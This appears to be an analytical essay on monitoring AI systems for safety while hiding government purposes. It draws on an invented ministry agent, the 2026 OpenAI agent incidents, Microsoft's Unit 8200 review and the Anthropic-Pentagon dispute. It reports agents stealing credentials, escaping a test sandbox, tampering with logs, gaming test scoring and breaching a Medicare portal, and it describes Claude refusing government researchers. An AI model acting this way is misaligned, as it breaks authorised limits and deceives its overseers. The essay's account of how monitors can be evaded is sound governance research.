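# Monitoring AI systems for safety without revealing how governments use them

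## What safety monitoring records, and why a repressive government may refuse it

Safety monitoring of an AI system means watching the system in use for behavior nobody intended. It relies mostly on logs. Software records the text that goes into a model, the text that comes out and the actions the model takes on other computers, and people or other programs search those records for signs of trouble. Some government bodies use AI models against their own citizens. Such a government has reason to want faults found, because a malfunctioning system can hurt its owner, but it also has reason to keep the logs secret, because they show what the government did. Whether monitoring can find faults while keeping the government's actions secret is an unsolved problem in AI governance. It is also a moral problem, because a company that builds such monitoring may be helping to hide repression.

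An invented case makes this concrete. An interior ministry runs an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps and uses other software along the way. The agent searches government records and drafts files on citizens. One evening an official tells it to prepare files on forty people who signed a petition. The tax database turns the agent away, and at two in the morning it logs in with a password it was never given, a tax clerk's, which it had come across in an old document. An ordinary log of that night would hold something like this:

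| Log entry | What it shows about the fault | What it shows about the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: prepare files on forty signatories of a petition | Nobody told the agent to use a clerk's password | What the ministry is doing, and to whom |
| Searches: forty names in police and travel records | Very little | All forty names |
| Login: tax database, 2 a.m., a clerk's password | The fault itself | The ministry wanted tax data that night |
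| Files opened: tax returns of six signatories | How far the intrusion went | Six names, and the kind of material the ministry wanted on them |

An engineer who wants to know whether the agent went wrong most needs the line recording the login. Logging in with someone else's password is a fault only if nobody authorised it. An engineer would normally check that in the instruction, but the instruction reveals the whole operation. A list of the passwords issued to the agent would work just as well and contain no names. Monitoring that hides purposes depends on finding substitutes like this.

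The *developer* is the company that trains and supplies a model, and the *operator* is the government body that runs or uses it, here the ministry. A *monitor* is software that reads the model's inputs, outputs or actions and flags suspected misbehaviour. The *recipient* is whoever receives the monitor's reports, such as the developer, an inspector or perhaps an international body. *Safety telemetry* is data collected to show whether the model behaves as its operator and developer intend, such as an alert about the clerk's password. *Purpose information* is anything that reveals what the operator uses the model for, on whom, and on whose orders.

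Telemetry is hard to share without also revealing what an AI system is used for. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call this the bundling problem, in which information that someone wants to share comes tied to information they would rather keep private. In their example, a bar needs to see a driver's licence only to check the holder's age, but the licence also shows height and eye colour.

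Safety telemetry looks for software that strays from its operator's intentions, so it does not flag abuse that the operator intends. Under China's zero-covid policy, a health code of green, yellow or red could decide whether a person was free to travel. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red in 2022 to keep them from travelling to a protest. The software did what the officials told it to do, so a safety monitor would have had nothing to flag. In the ministry's case, the monitor would flag the password, which is a fault, but not the order to draft forty files.

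### Why an operator would want to know

Even a ministry that spies on petitioners does not want its own AI agent entering the tax office's systems without authorisation. An agent that steals one password may steal others, including those that protect the ministry's informants or its officers' records. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) treats this sort of behaviour as a warning sign. It defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. One of its seven indicators is unauthorised resource acquisition, which covers entering restricted systems and gaining elevated permissions. A single stolen password is far from loss of control, but it is useful to learn of such incidents early. The paper places isolated incidents in live use at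 level 2 on its warning scale of 0 to 5.

Two incidents in 2026 showed that such faults happen in practice. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to solve their test problems. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on 20 July. A monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June about suspicious network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to a test run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, and the cyber tests resumed two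 days later.

Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both organisations that study AI risk, then examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned channel, and that agents' efforts to fool the test's scoring included attempts to tamper with logs. These attempts matter for the design of monitors because a log is weak evidence if the agent can alter it.

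The other incident involved a government directly. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI discovered the breach through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and its security team had recorded it internally by 12 August. The team emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff came across the message the next afternoon. The portal held aggregated data, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026)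 reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

Both cases are evidence that an organisation can own the logs, and even receive the alert, and still discover misbehaviour late. They are little evidence of how often a ministry's deployed agent would misbehave, because they involved OpenAI's internal agents running without the usual safeguards.

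Detection may also be getting harder. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and monitors read that text for signs of bad intent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of Astra, the model it was then rolling out, found a substantial decline in how much monitors can learn about misbehaviour from this reasoning. When they learn less from it, they have to rely more on the instruction, the searches and the files opened, which in the ministry's case are the parts of the record that contain the names.

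### Why it may refuse the logs anyway

Exposure abroad is the only danger that is well documented publicly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT account that the company banned and linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign critics. From those drafts and matching traces on the open internet, OpenAI described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The company's lead investigator told reporters that the activity had "revealed a lot" about China's strategy for influence operations and cross-border repression, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

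OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an earlier case that resembles the invented ministry even more closely. A user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, asked for help with a proposal for a warning system that would compare transport bookings with police records and flag travel by people it classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. OpenAI could not confirm that any government body ever used such a tool, but it published the plan based on the prompt alone.

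OpenAI made both discoveries while looking for misuse by its customers, not through safety telemetry in the sense used here, and the models were working normally. But a safety monitor would read the same text, so a security service that has seen the two reports could conclude that letting a foreign developer keep logs risks exposing its operations. That any government has concluded this is an inference. According to the February report, the Chinese operation also used locally run models, which leave no record with a foreign supplier, but cost and availability would explain that choice equally well.

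Other motives are plausible but have even less evidence behind them. A log that lists a unit, a date and forty targets would help a foreign government decide whom to sanction. After a change of regime, a prosecutor could use the same log, since it may show who gave the order. A foreign intelligence service could steal it, or get it from a developer under its own jurisdiction. No government seems to have publicly cited any of these as its reason for refusing AI logs, though a government with such reasons would be unlikely to announce them. The nearest precedent concerns a state's liability rather than the prosecution of officials. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount how the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified an activist, Nikolay Glukhin, after a one-man demonstration in 2019, and how he won a ruling against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023. Russia had left the court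 by then, but the case shows that a state's use of surveillance technology can be challenged in court years later.

Political science offers some support for the general pattern. *Why Do Autocrats Disclose?* reports that autocracies disclose less than democracies and that a closed information environment protects them from mass unrest. But Princeton SPIA's *Q&A*, an interview about a book on transparency and political stability, links greater openness in autocracies to fewer coups as well as more mass uprisings, so a ruler deciding what to publish has to weigh one risk against the other. Some scholars dispute the direction of causation, and all of this work concerns economic data, which is very different from an AI system's audit trail.

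A repressive government may also refuse monitoring because its officials fear rivals inside the regime. *Why Do Autocrats Disclose?* argues that some leaders release information because doing so threatens competing members of the elite. An interior minister may not want a complete record of his AI agent's work to exist anywhere, even in a vault in his own capital, because a rival could later get hold of it. The paper is about economic statistics, so applying its argument to AI logs is an inference.

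Different parts of a government can disagree about whether to accept monitoring. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that local officials under orders to deliver stability may suppress alerts or underreport incidents. China's central government suspected local tampering with air pollution readings and introduced automatic monitoring to stop it. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings just before and just after the switch in each city, and found an immediate and lasting 35 per cent rise in reported PM10, a measure of airborne particles. The sudden rise suggests that the earlier readings were too low. An authoritarian government will therefore sometimes install monitoring that its own officials cannot easily falsify, when the reports go to the central government. By analogy, a head of government might welcome AI telemetry that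 the interior ministry would oppose, and who receives the data could matter more than which technology collects it.

A repressive government may also refuse safety monitoring because exposing an AI system's failures could weaken its control over citizens. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI surveillance works partly by bluff. People censor themselves because they believe the system sees everything, and that belief weakens once they watch it fail. They urge democracies and civil society groups to document and publicise the failures of AI systems that autocracies use. A report that the ministry's agent broke its own rules forty times last year would suit that purpose well, even with every citizen's name removed.

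### The proposal, and how to test it

The proposed solution is to split the log, sharing the safety telemetry and withholding the information about purpose. A designer could do this in three ways, or combine them. The monitor could run inside an *enclave*, a hardware-isolated area of a chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and release only its findings. It could send *anomaly reports*, short messages in a fixed format that identify the kind of event flagged but omit the underlying text. The ministry's monitor, for example, would report only "agent used a password not issued to it". Or software could combine thousands of sessions into aggregate summaries, which would show the recipient how often agents misused passwords in a month without revealing any individual session.

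Nobody seems to have published this exact proposal for repressive states. The closest is from Bluemke and colleagues, who suggest that model owners could use privacy-preserving techniques to check a model's outputs against quality guidelines without seeing users' personal information, for example in therapy apps. The technical task is similar, but the moral position is nearly the reverse, because secrecy in a therapy app protects the person described in the records, while secrecy in a government ministry protects the officials who compile records on other people.

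Any version of the proposal has to face four tests:

1. Does it detect misbehaviour?
2. Does it hide the purpose?
3. Can both sides verify it?
4. Can anyone act on the result?

Detecting a fault depends on the monitor having enough information to recognise it, and on the agent being unable to alter that information. It also depends on *completeness*, the assurance that all of an operator's AI use passes through the monitor. If a ministry sent its routine work through a monitored agent and gave the petition to an unmonitored model, the monitor's reports would be accurate but nearly worthless.

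*Metadata*, which is data about use other than its content, such as time, volume, location and billing, can reveal the purpose even after names are deleted. If the ministry's agent runs all night before every banned demonstration, a recipient can guess why without seeing any text. The wording of an anomaly report can also leak information, since "unauthorised access to tax records" reveals more than "unauthorised access".

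The ministry needs to verify that the monitor sends out no more than it agreed to, and the recipient needs to verify that the ministry hasn't altered the reports. Bluemke and colleagues call the recipient's difficulty the edit problem, since the recipient can't tell whether whoever stores a piece of information changed it before passing it on. A trusted third party would be another body that knows everything and could misuse it. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident relied on ordinary human arrangements. Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, and OpenAI could redact their report. They stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says otherwise. This worked because OpenAI wanted outsiders to look, whereas a ministry with something to hide would use the power to redact to conceal it.

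The last test is easy to neglect, and it was decisive in both 2026 incidents. The June alert reached people who judged it harmless, and the Medicare warning sat in a public inbox. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI has said that the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting misalignment, the company's term for unintended behaviour by a model. A developer that learns only that an agent somewhere used the wrong password may know too little to repair the model, and has no authority to make a foreign ministry switch the agent off. The developer could threaten to end the service, but this would have no effect if the ministry holds its own copy of the model on its own computers.

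## Microsoft's review of Unit 8200, done without reading the customer's data

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the services it sold to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, which does roughly the work of the US National Security Agency. Microsoft says it did so without opening any of the unit's files. The investigation concerned misuse by people rather than a model malfunction, but it is relevant to the idea of a split log because a large supplier used its own records, rather than the customer's content, to try to work out what the customer was doing.

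### The report of August 2025

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published a joint investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how Unit 8200 moved recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank onto Azure, the service through which Microsoft rents out storage and computing power. The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and drew on leaked Microsoft documents.

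According to +972 Magazine, the unit's then commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a customised, segregated area within Azure. Engineers from both organisations then built it, in daily contact with each other. The unit told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70 per cent of its data there, including secret and top-secret material. Its own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of people it classed as suspects, and with Azure it could keep the calls of millions. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

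Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for ten minutes, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians through its services. The Israeli military first said that its agreements with companies were legally supervised. After publication, it added that Microsoft had never stored or processed data for it. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement three months earlier that it sold Azure cloud services to the defence ministry.

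The leaks also contain direct evidence that at least one government feared legal exposure through a foreign supplier. In 2022 Israel's justice and finance ministries warned that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over stored data suspected of having been used to violate human rights. The Justice Ministry also warned in an opinion that French and German supply-chain laws might lead to orders restricting services to Israel. Unit 8200 went ahead anyway because it wanted more capacity than military servers could offer.

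### What Microsoft examined and what it left closed

Microsoft had already investigated once, after earlier press reports and staff protests. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

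The August report led to a second review, for which Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling on 15 August, with technical consultants to assist it. On 25 September Smith, the company's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had read business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and that Microsoft had at no point opened the ministry's content. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says the law firm and its consultants did not open it either.

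Smith said the records supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, including specific storage and AI services. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Some press accounts went further than Microsoft. SecurityWeek reported that the review had "determined" that the ministry used the products for mass surveillance. Microsoft has never publicly confirmed that the files were intercepted calls, and it has not listed which parts of the Guardian's account its evidence did not support.

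Leaked commercial records from earlier in the war suggest how much such material can show. According to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, translation made up about half of the AI services that the defence ministry bought from Microsoft in the first year of the war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. The rest included speech-to-text and document analysis tools. Compared with the month before the war, the army's monthly consumption was seven times higher in October 2023 and 64 times higher by March 2024. The Associated Press, in an investigation carried by Fortune (2025), put the March figure at nearly 200 times the level of the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October. The two counts start from different baselines and may cover different services, so they need not conflict. Both show that the war sharply increased the army's use of AI,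 but not what any unit translated or asked.

Storage figures alone do not show what the data contained or which unit it belonged to. By July 2025 the Israeli military kept 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. +972 Magazine equates this to roughly 200 million hours of audio, or about 58 megabytes an hour, which is correct only if all the files were audio. The documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft. GeekWire cites a lower figure from the Guardian, up to 8,000 terabytes, for the intercepted calls alone.

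Business records could not settle the questions that matter most to the people recorded. An invoice for storage does not show whose calls the unit kept, whether a court had approved the interception, or whether a recording was linked to an airstrike. The journalists got their information about the airstrikes from intelligence officers.

### The move, the cut-off and the new controls

Unit 8200 had reportedly moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. According to GeekWire, the Guardian's sources said the unit took the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to store it on Amazon Web Services, a rival cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's request for comment. Military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, and that its operations were not damaged (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's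 Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). The officials had an obvious interest in playing down the loss, but if they were right, the unit lost little more than a supplier.

A complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which regulates Microsoft in the European Union, alleges that the company helped with the move. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties submitted screenshots from Microsoft whistleblowers. The screenshots purport to show Microsoft raising the ministry's storage quotas, which limit how much data a customer can transfer at once. The transfer allegedly began on 7 August, the day after the Guardian's report and eight days before Microsoft opened its review. The council accuses Microsoft of concealing evidence from European regulators.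 Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025), an Agence France-Presse story, attributes the complaint to the campaign group Eko and quotes the commission as saying it was assessing the complaint.

Microsoft answered that customers own their data, that the customer chose to transfer it, and that the transfer "in no way impeded" the investigation. The last claim is plausible in a narrow sense, since the investigators had already ruled out opening the files. But the transfer would have seriously impeded a regulator or court with the power to open them. The lawsuit against Cisco tests more directly whether a supplier in that position is complicit in a wrong.

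The summary of June 2026 confirmed the September findings and announced five measures:

- a stricter review of national security contracts before Microsoft signs them;
- a review of how it oversees staff security clearances in certain countries outside the United States;
- periodic checks on how its policies apply as a project or a conflict changes;
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use;
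- a channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) presents these measures as strengthening governance. They do strengthen procedure, but none gives Microsoft a new technical way to see how a customer uses its cloud. According to the summary, Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation.

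Critics had called the response too narrow from the start. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the cut-off but wanted Microsoft to investigate all its contracts with Israel. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign whose members include Microsoft workers, called the cut-off an "unprecedented, but insufficient" win and demanded that the company end all its business with the Israeli military. The campaign later dismissed the final summary as a whitewash, according to HG's *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft 'sham' investigation* (2026) in The Canary, a partisan site sympathetic to the campaign. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that the summary leaves out the departure of Microsoft Israel's chief, Alon Haimovich, and several of its managers. The Israeli newspaper Globes had reported that Microsoft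 was investigating whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems.

### How much the closed files gave away

The purpose of Unit 8200's project became apparent even though Microsoft did not read the unit's content. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the project was, but that anyone could guess. The unit had told them it was out of server space and the files were audio. Those two facts and the customer's name suggest an archive of intercepted calls, even to someone who has not heard a recording. If the whistleblowers' screenshots are genuine, the quota records are just as revealing, because they show a customer hurrying to move an enormous volume of data the day after a newspaper wrote about it.

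The case supports the worry that metadata can reveal a customer's purpose even when a monitor withholds all text. Some of the revealing details came from ordinary commercial dealings, so a monitor's designer would have to count invoices, support requests and quota changes as part of what the developer learns.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first looks, for two reasons. First, Microsoft's "business records" included emails and messages as well as metadata. An engineer's email may state a customer's purpose outright, and Microsoft has not published which kind of record persuaded it. Second, Microsoft's May 2025 review found nothing, even though the company presumably already held the storage and billing records. By August the reviewers had a precise allegation to check, which named a unit, a country and a type of file. Storage in the Netherlands means much more once someone has claimed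 that a call archive is kept there. Metadata may therefore be more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. Or perhaps nobody examined the storage records in May, since Microsoft mentions only interviews and documents.

The difference hardly matters for the government's secrecy, because foreign intelligence services and journalists often begin with a suspicion, but it matters a lot for discovering abuse, since somebody has to suspect something first.

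A government can also make its metadata less revealing. It can buy through one account shared by many agencies, which hides each agency's share, much as outsiders could not tell how much of the data was Unit 8200's because dozens of Israeli units made purchases. It can pay a flat fee for more capacity than it needs, so that busy and quiet months look the same. Or it can run the software on its own isolated machines. About a third of the ministry's purchases in the earlier leak were for "air-gapped" systems, which are cut off from the internet. Those purchases still appeared in Microsoft's books, but the company cannot see what customers do with software on their own hardware. All these methods cost money, and using isolated machines also removes any assurance that the monitoring records are complete.

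### Who finds out when the supplier cannot look

Microsoft has conceded that it needed information from outsiders. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and said some of its sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The unit had reportedly been storing calls on Azure since 2022. If the reporting is right, the abuse went on for about three years, and Microsoft acted only after Israeli intelligence officers and Microsoft insiders had talked to journalists.

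The closed files explain only part of that delay, because people inside the company already had much of the relevant knowledge. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from a think tank on business and human rights, reports that some Microsoft engineers apparently knew the data included raw intelligence, and that staff in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, seemed to understand its military purpose. It argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed employees said little. Without opening a file, headquarters could have pressed those employees or asked the unit why it needed a private area of the cloud, but it could not have checked their answers while the content stayed closed.

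Microsoft's rule against reading customers' content made it dependent on what people chose to disclose. Its own staff did not speak up, so it was left to journalists to find the abuse. Three of the five new measures, on clearances, guidance and anonymous reporting, are meant to make employees more likely to speak up. The review of clearances may be the most important, because an employee who holds a foreign government's security clearance may be legally unable to tell headquarters what a project is for. Microsoft has not said that this happened with Unit 8200.

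None of this would transfer easily to a sealed monitor in a repressive state. Microsoft's engineers knew about the project because they built it with the unit, but an automated monitor is meant to work without the developer's staff seeing anything. An official in an authoritarian interior ministry would also probably risk more by speaking to reporters than the officers who spoke to +972 did. If no engineer sees the work and no official dares to talk, a petition list like the one in the invented case could stay secret for good, even if the monitor reliably reported stolen passwords.

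Berger argues that a company that supplies the infrastructure may be one of the few effective checks on surveillance, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security and watchdogs inside the security establishment cannot be relied on to restrain it. He also points out that no one elected Microsoft to decide which intelligence programmes are legitimate, and warns that security agencies may stop using private suppliers if they fear a sudden cut-off, which would end that check.

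### Confidentiality as a duty to every customer

Microsoft's defence is that it owes confidentiality to all its customers, including the ones it dislikes. This argument is serious because hospitals, law firms and human rights groups store files on the same kind of cloud, and they could not trust a supplier that read them whenever a newspaper made an accusation. Governments might also be tempted to demand that a company able to open any customer's files do so for them. In this case, opening the files would have meant strangers at Microsoft or its law firm intruding on Palestinians' privacy a second time by listening to their phone calls.

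Smith based both the ban on mass surveillance and the refusal to open customer content on privacy as a fundamental right. The weakness in this reasoning is that the files reportedly consisted of conversations between other people, who had no contract with Microsoft. Keeping the unit's files confidential therefore protected its ability to keep those people's conversations.

The duty of confidentiality also covers less than Microsoft's conduct might suggest. It is a good reason not to read a customer's files on suspicion, but it does not excuse a supplier from asking, before the contract is signed, why a signals intelligence agency wants a custom-built store for audio. Microsoft's response shows that a supplier can act without reading the files. It withdrew the services on the evidence it had and left the ministry to show that its use had been legitimate. An outside auditor could have investigated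 further without giving Microsoft the files, but only with the customer's consent, which a customer with something to hide would refuse.

The duty cannot make the ban on mass surveillance enforceable. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance throughout the years when Unit 8200 reportedly stored the calls, but Microsoft took no action until outsiders brought it evidence.

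## Who can see how AI models are used on US classified networks

Microsoft had Unit 8200's files and chose not to open them. A company whose AI model runs on a classified network may not have that choice, because the government keeps the network apart from the internet and admits only people with security clearance. Court proceedings in a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made public what one such company can and cannot see. Much of the detail comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in Anthropic's favour on 27 August.

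### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version built for national security customers. Its terms of use were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

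In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted this to include even the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

In his emails to the department, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave reasons concerning both the model and the customer. He wrote that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that if an analyst used it for surveillance, it might collect more about Americans than the analyst intended. He also argued that existing law was not written to address the forms of surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would permit too much. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

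Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of sensitive defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

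Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. He argued publicly that the commander-in-chief and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote the formal justification, a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, that the model's behaviour could "drift", and that the company's terms, which were stricter than the law, gave it a veto over operations. In a later declaration he said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. He also objected that an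 Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. By then, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage anything, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticising the Pentagon in public. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract, which is hard to square with a fear of sabotage. Lin issued a permanent injunction but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

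The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the second law. It refused in April to suspend that designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this statute covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which the majority read as requiring no hostile intent. The majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot change the model afterwards. It also concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

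The two courts drew different conclusions from much the same facts. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin had noted that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She found no sign that the company had tried to stop the operation, and the administrative record did not show whether the executive's question was about law, morality or Claude's competence.

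Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, Lin's injunction and the other designation both remain in force, so the Pentagon can still tell contractors to remove Claude from their defence work.

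### What a developer can observe

The litigation produced an unusually clear account of what a developer can see, because Anthropic had to show that it did not have a back door into its models, as the government had alleged. Anthropic's head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, described the arrangement in a sworn declaration that the government did not rebut. Anthropic hands over the model and cannot read the department's prompts. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. To alter Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it.

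Claude Gov contains a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Presumably the department or the contractor hosting the model holds them. The prohibition on mass surveillance was therefore purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically and had no direct way to learn whether the department had broken it.

This is already a crude version of the split log. The monitor scores the prompts, and the developer learns nothing about their purpose or about the model's faults, so it could not repair a model whose scores had been alarming for months. It is not public whether anyone in the government reads the scores or what kinds of risk they measure.

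OpenAI describes a very different arrangement. It reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and published an account the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses, which OpenAI calls red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The agreement still allows "all lawful purposes", which is nearly the wording that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI argues that its red lines are safer anyway because it does not rely on the contract alone. The models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI operates, including classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and suspicious. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

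| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer read prompts? | No | Not stated |
| What does the monitor do? | Scores prompts for risk, with no power to block | OpenAI runs classifiers and can update them |
| Who receives the results? | Not Anthropic; presumably the department or its contractor | Not stated |
| Do the developer's staff work inside? | Anthropic supplies the model and responds to feedback | Cleared engineers help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
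| How good is the evidence? | Sworn and unrebutted, but from Anthropic's own executive | OpenAI's public announcement |

The entries marked "not stated" matter most here. A classifier could block a suspicious request and keep no record, store the text for a cleared OpenAI researcher to read, or send headquarters a monthly count. All three would fit OpenAI's description, though the first would make the claim of independent verification hard to defend. OpenAI's account does not mention logs. In an internal memo that the news site The Information reportedly obtained, Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, and the published terms give too little detail to settle who was right. OpenAI had a stronger case when it argued that usage policies alone are weak safeguards, since Anthropic's own evidence in court showed that it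 could not enforce its policy.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept, a US news site, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. Most concern deals that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four deals include an "information sharing" provision for a two-way exchange of data between the company and the department. The provision could cover test results and bug reports without giving a company any classified prompts, so it is weak evidence that developers see how soldiers use their models. One document reflects OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, but when Biddle wrote, the government had not yet handed over the equivalent documents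 for the other three companies. Many of the pages are heavily redacted.

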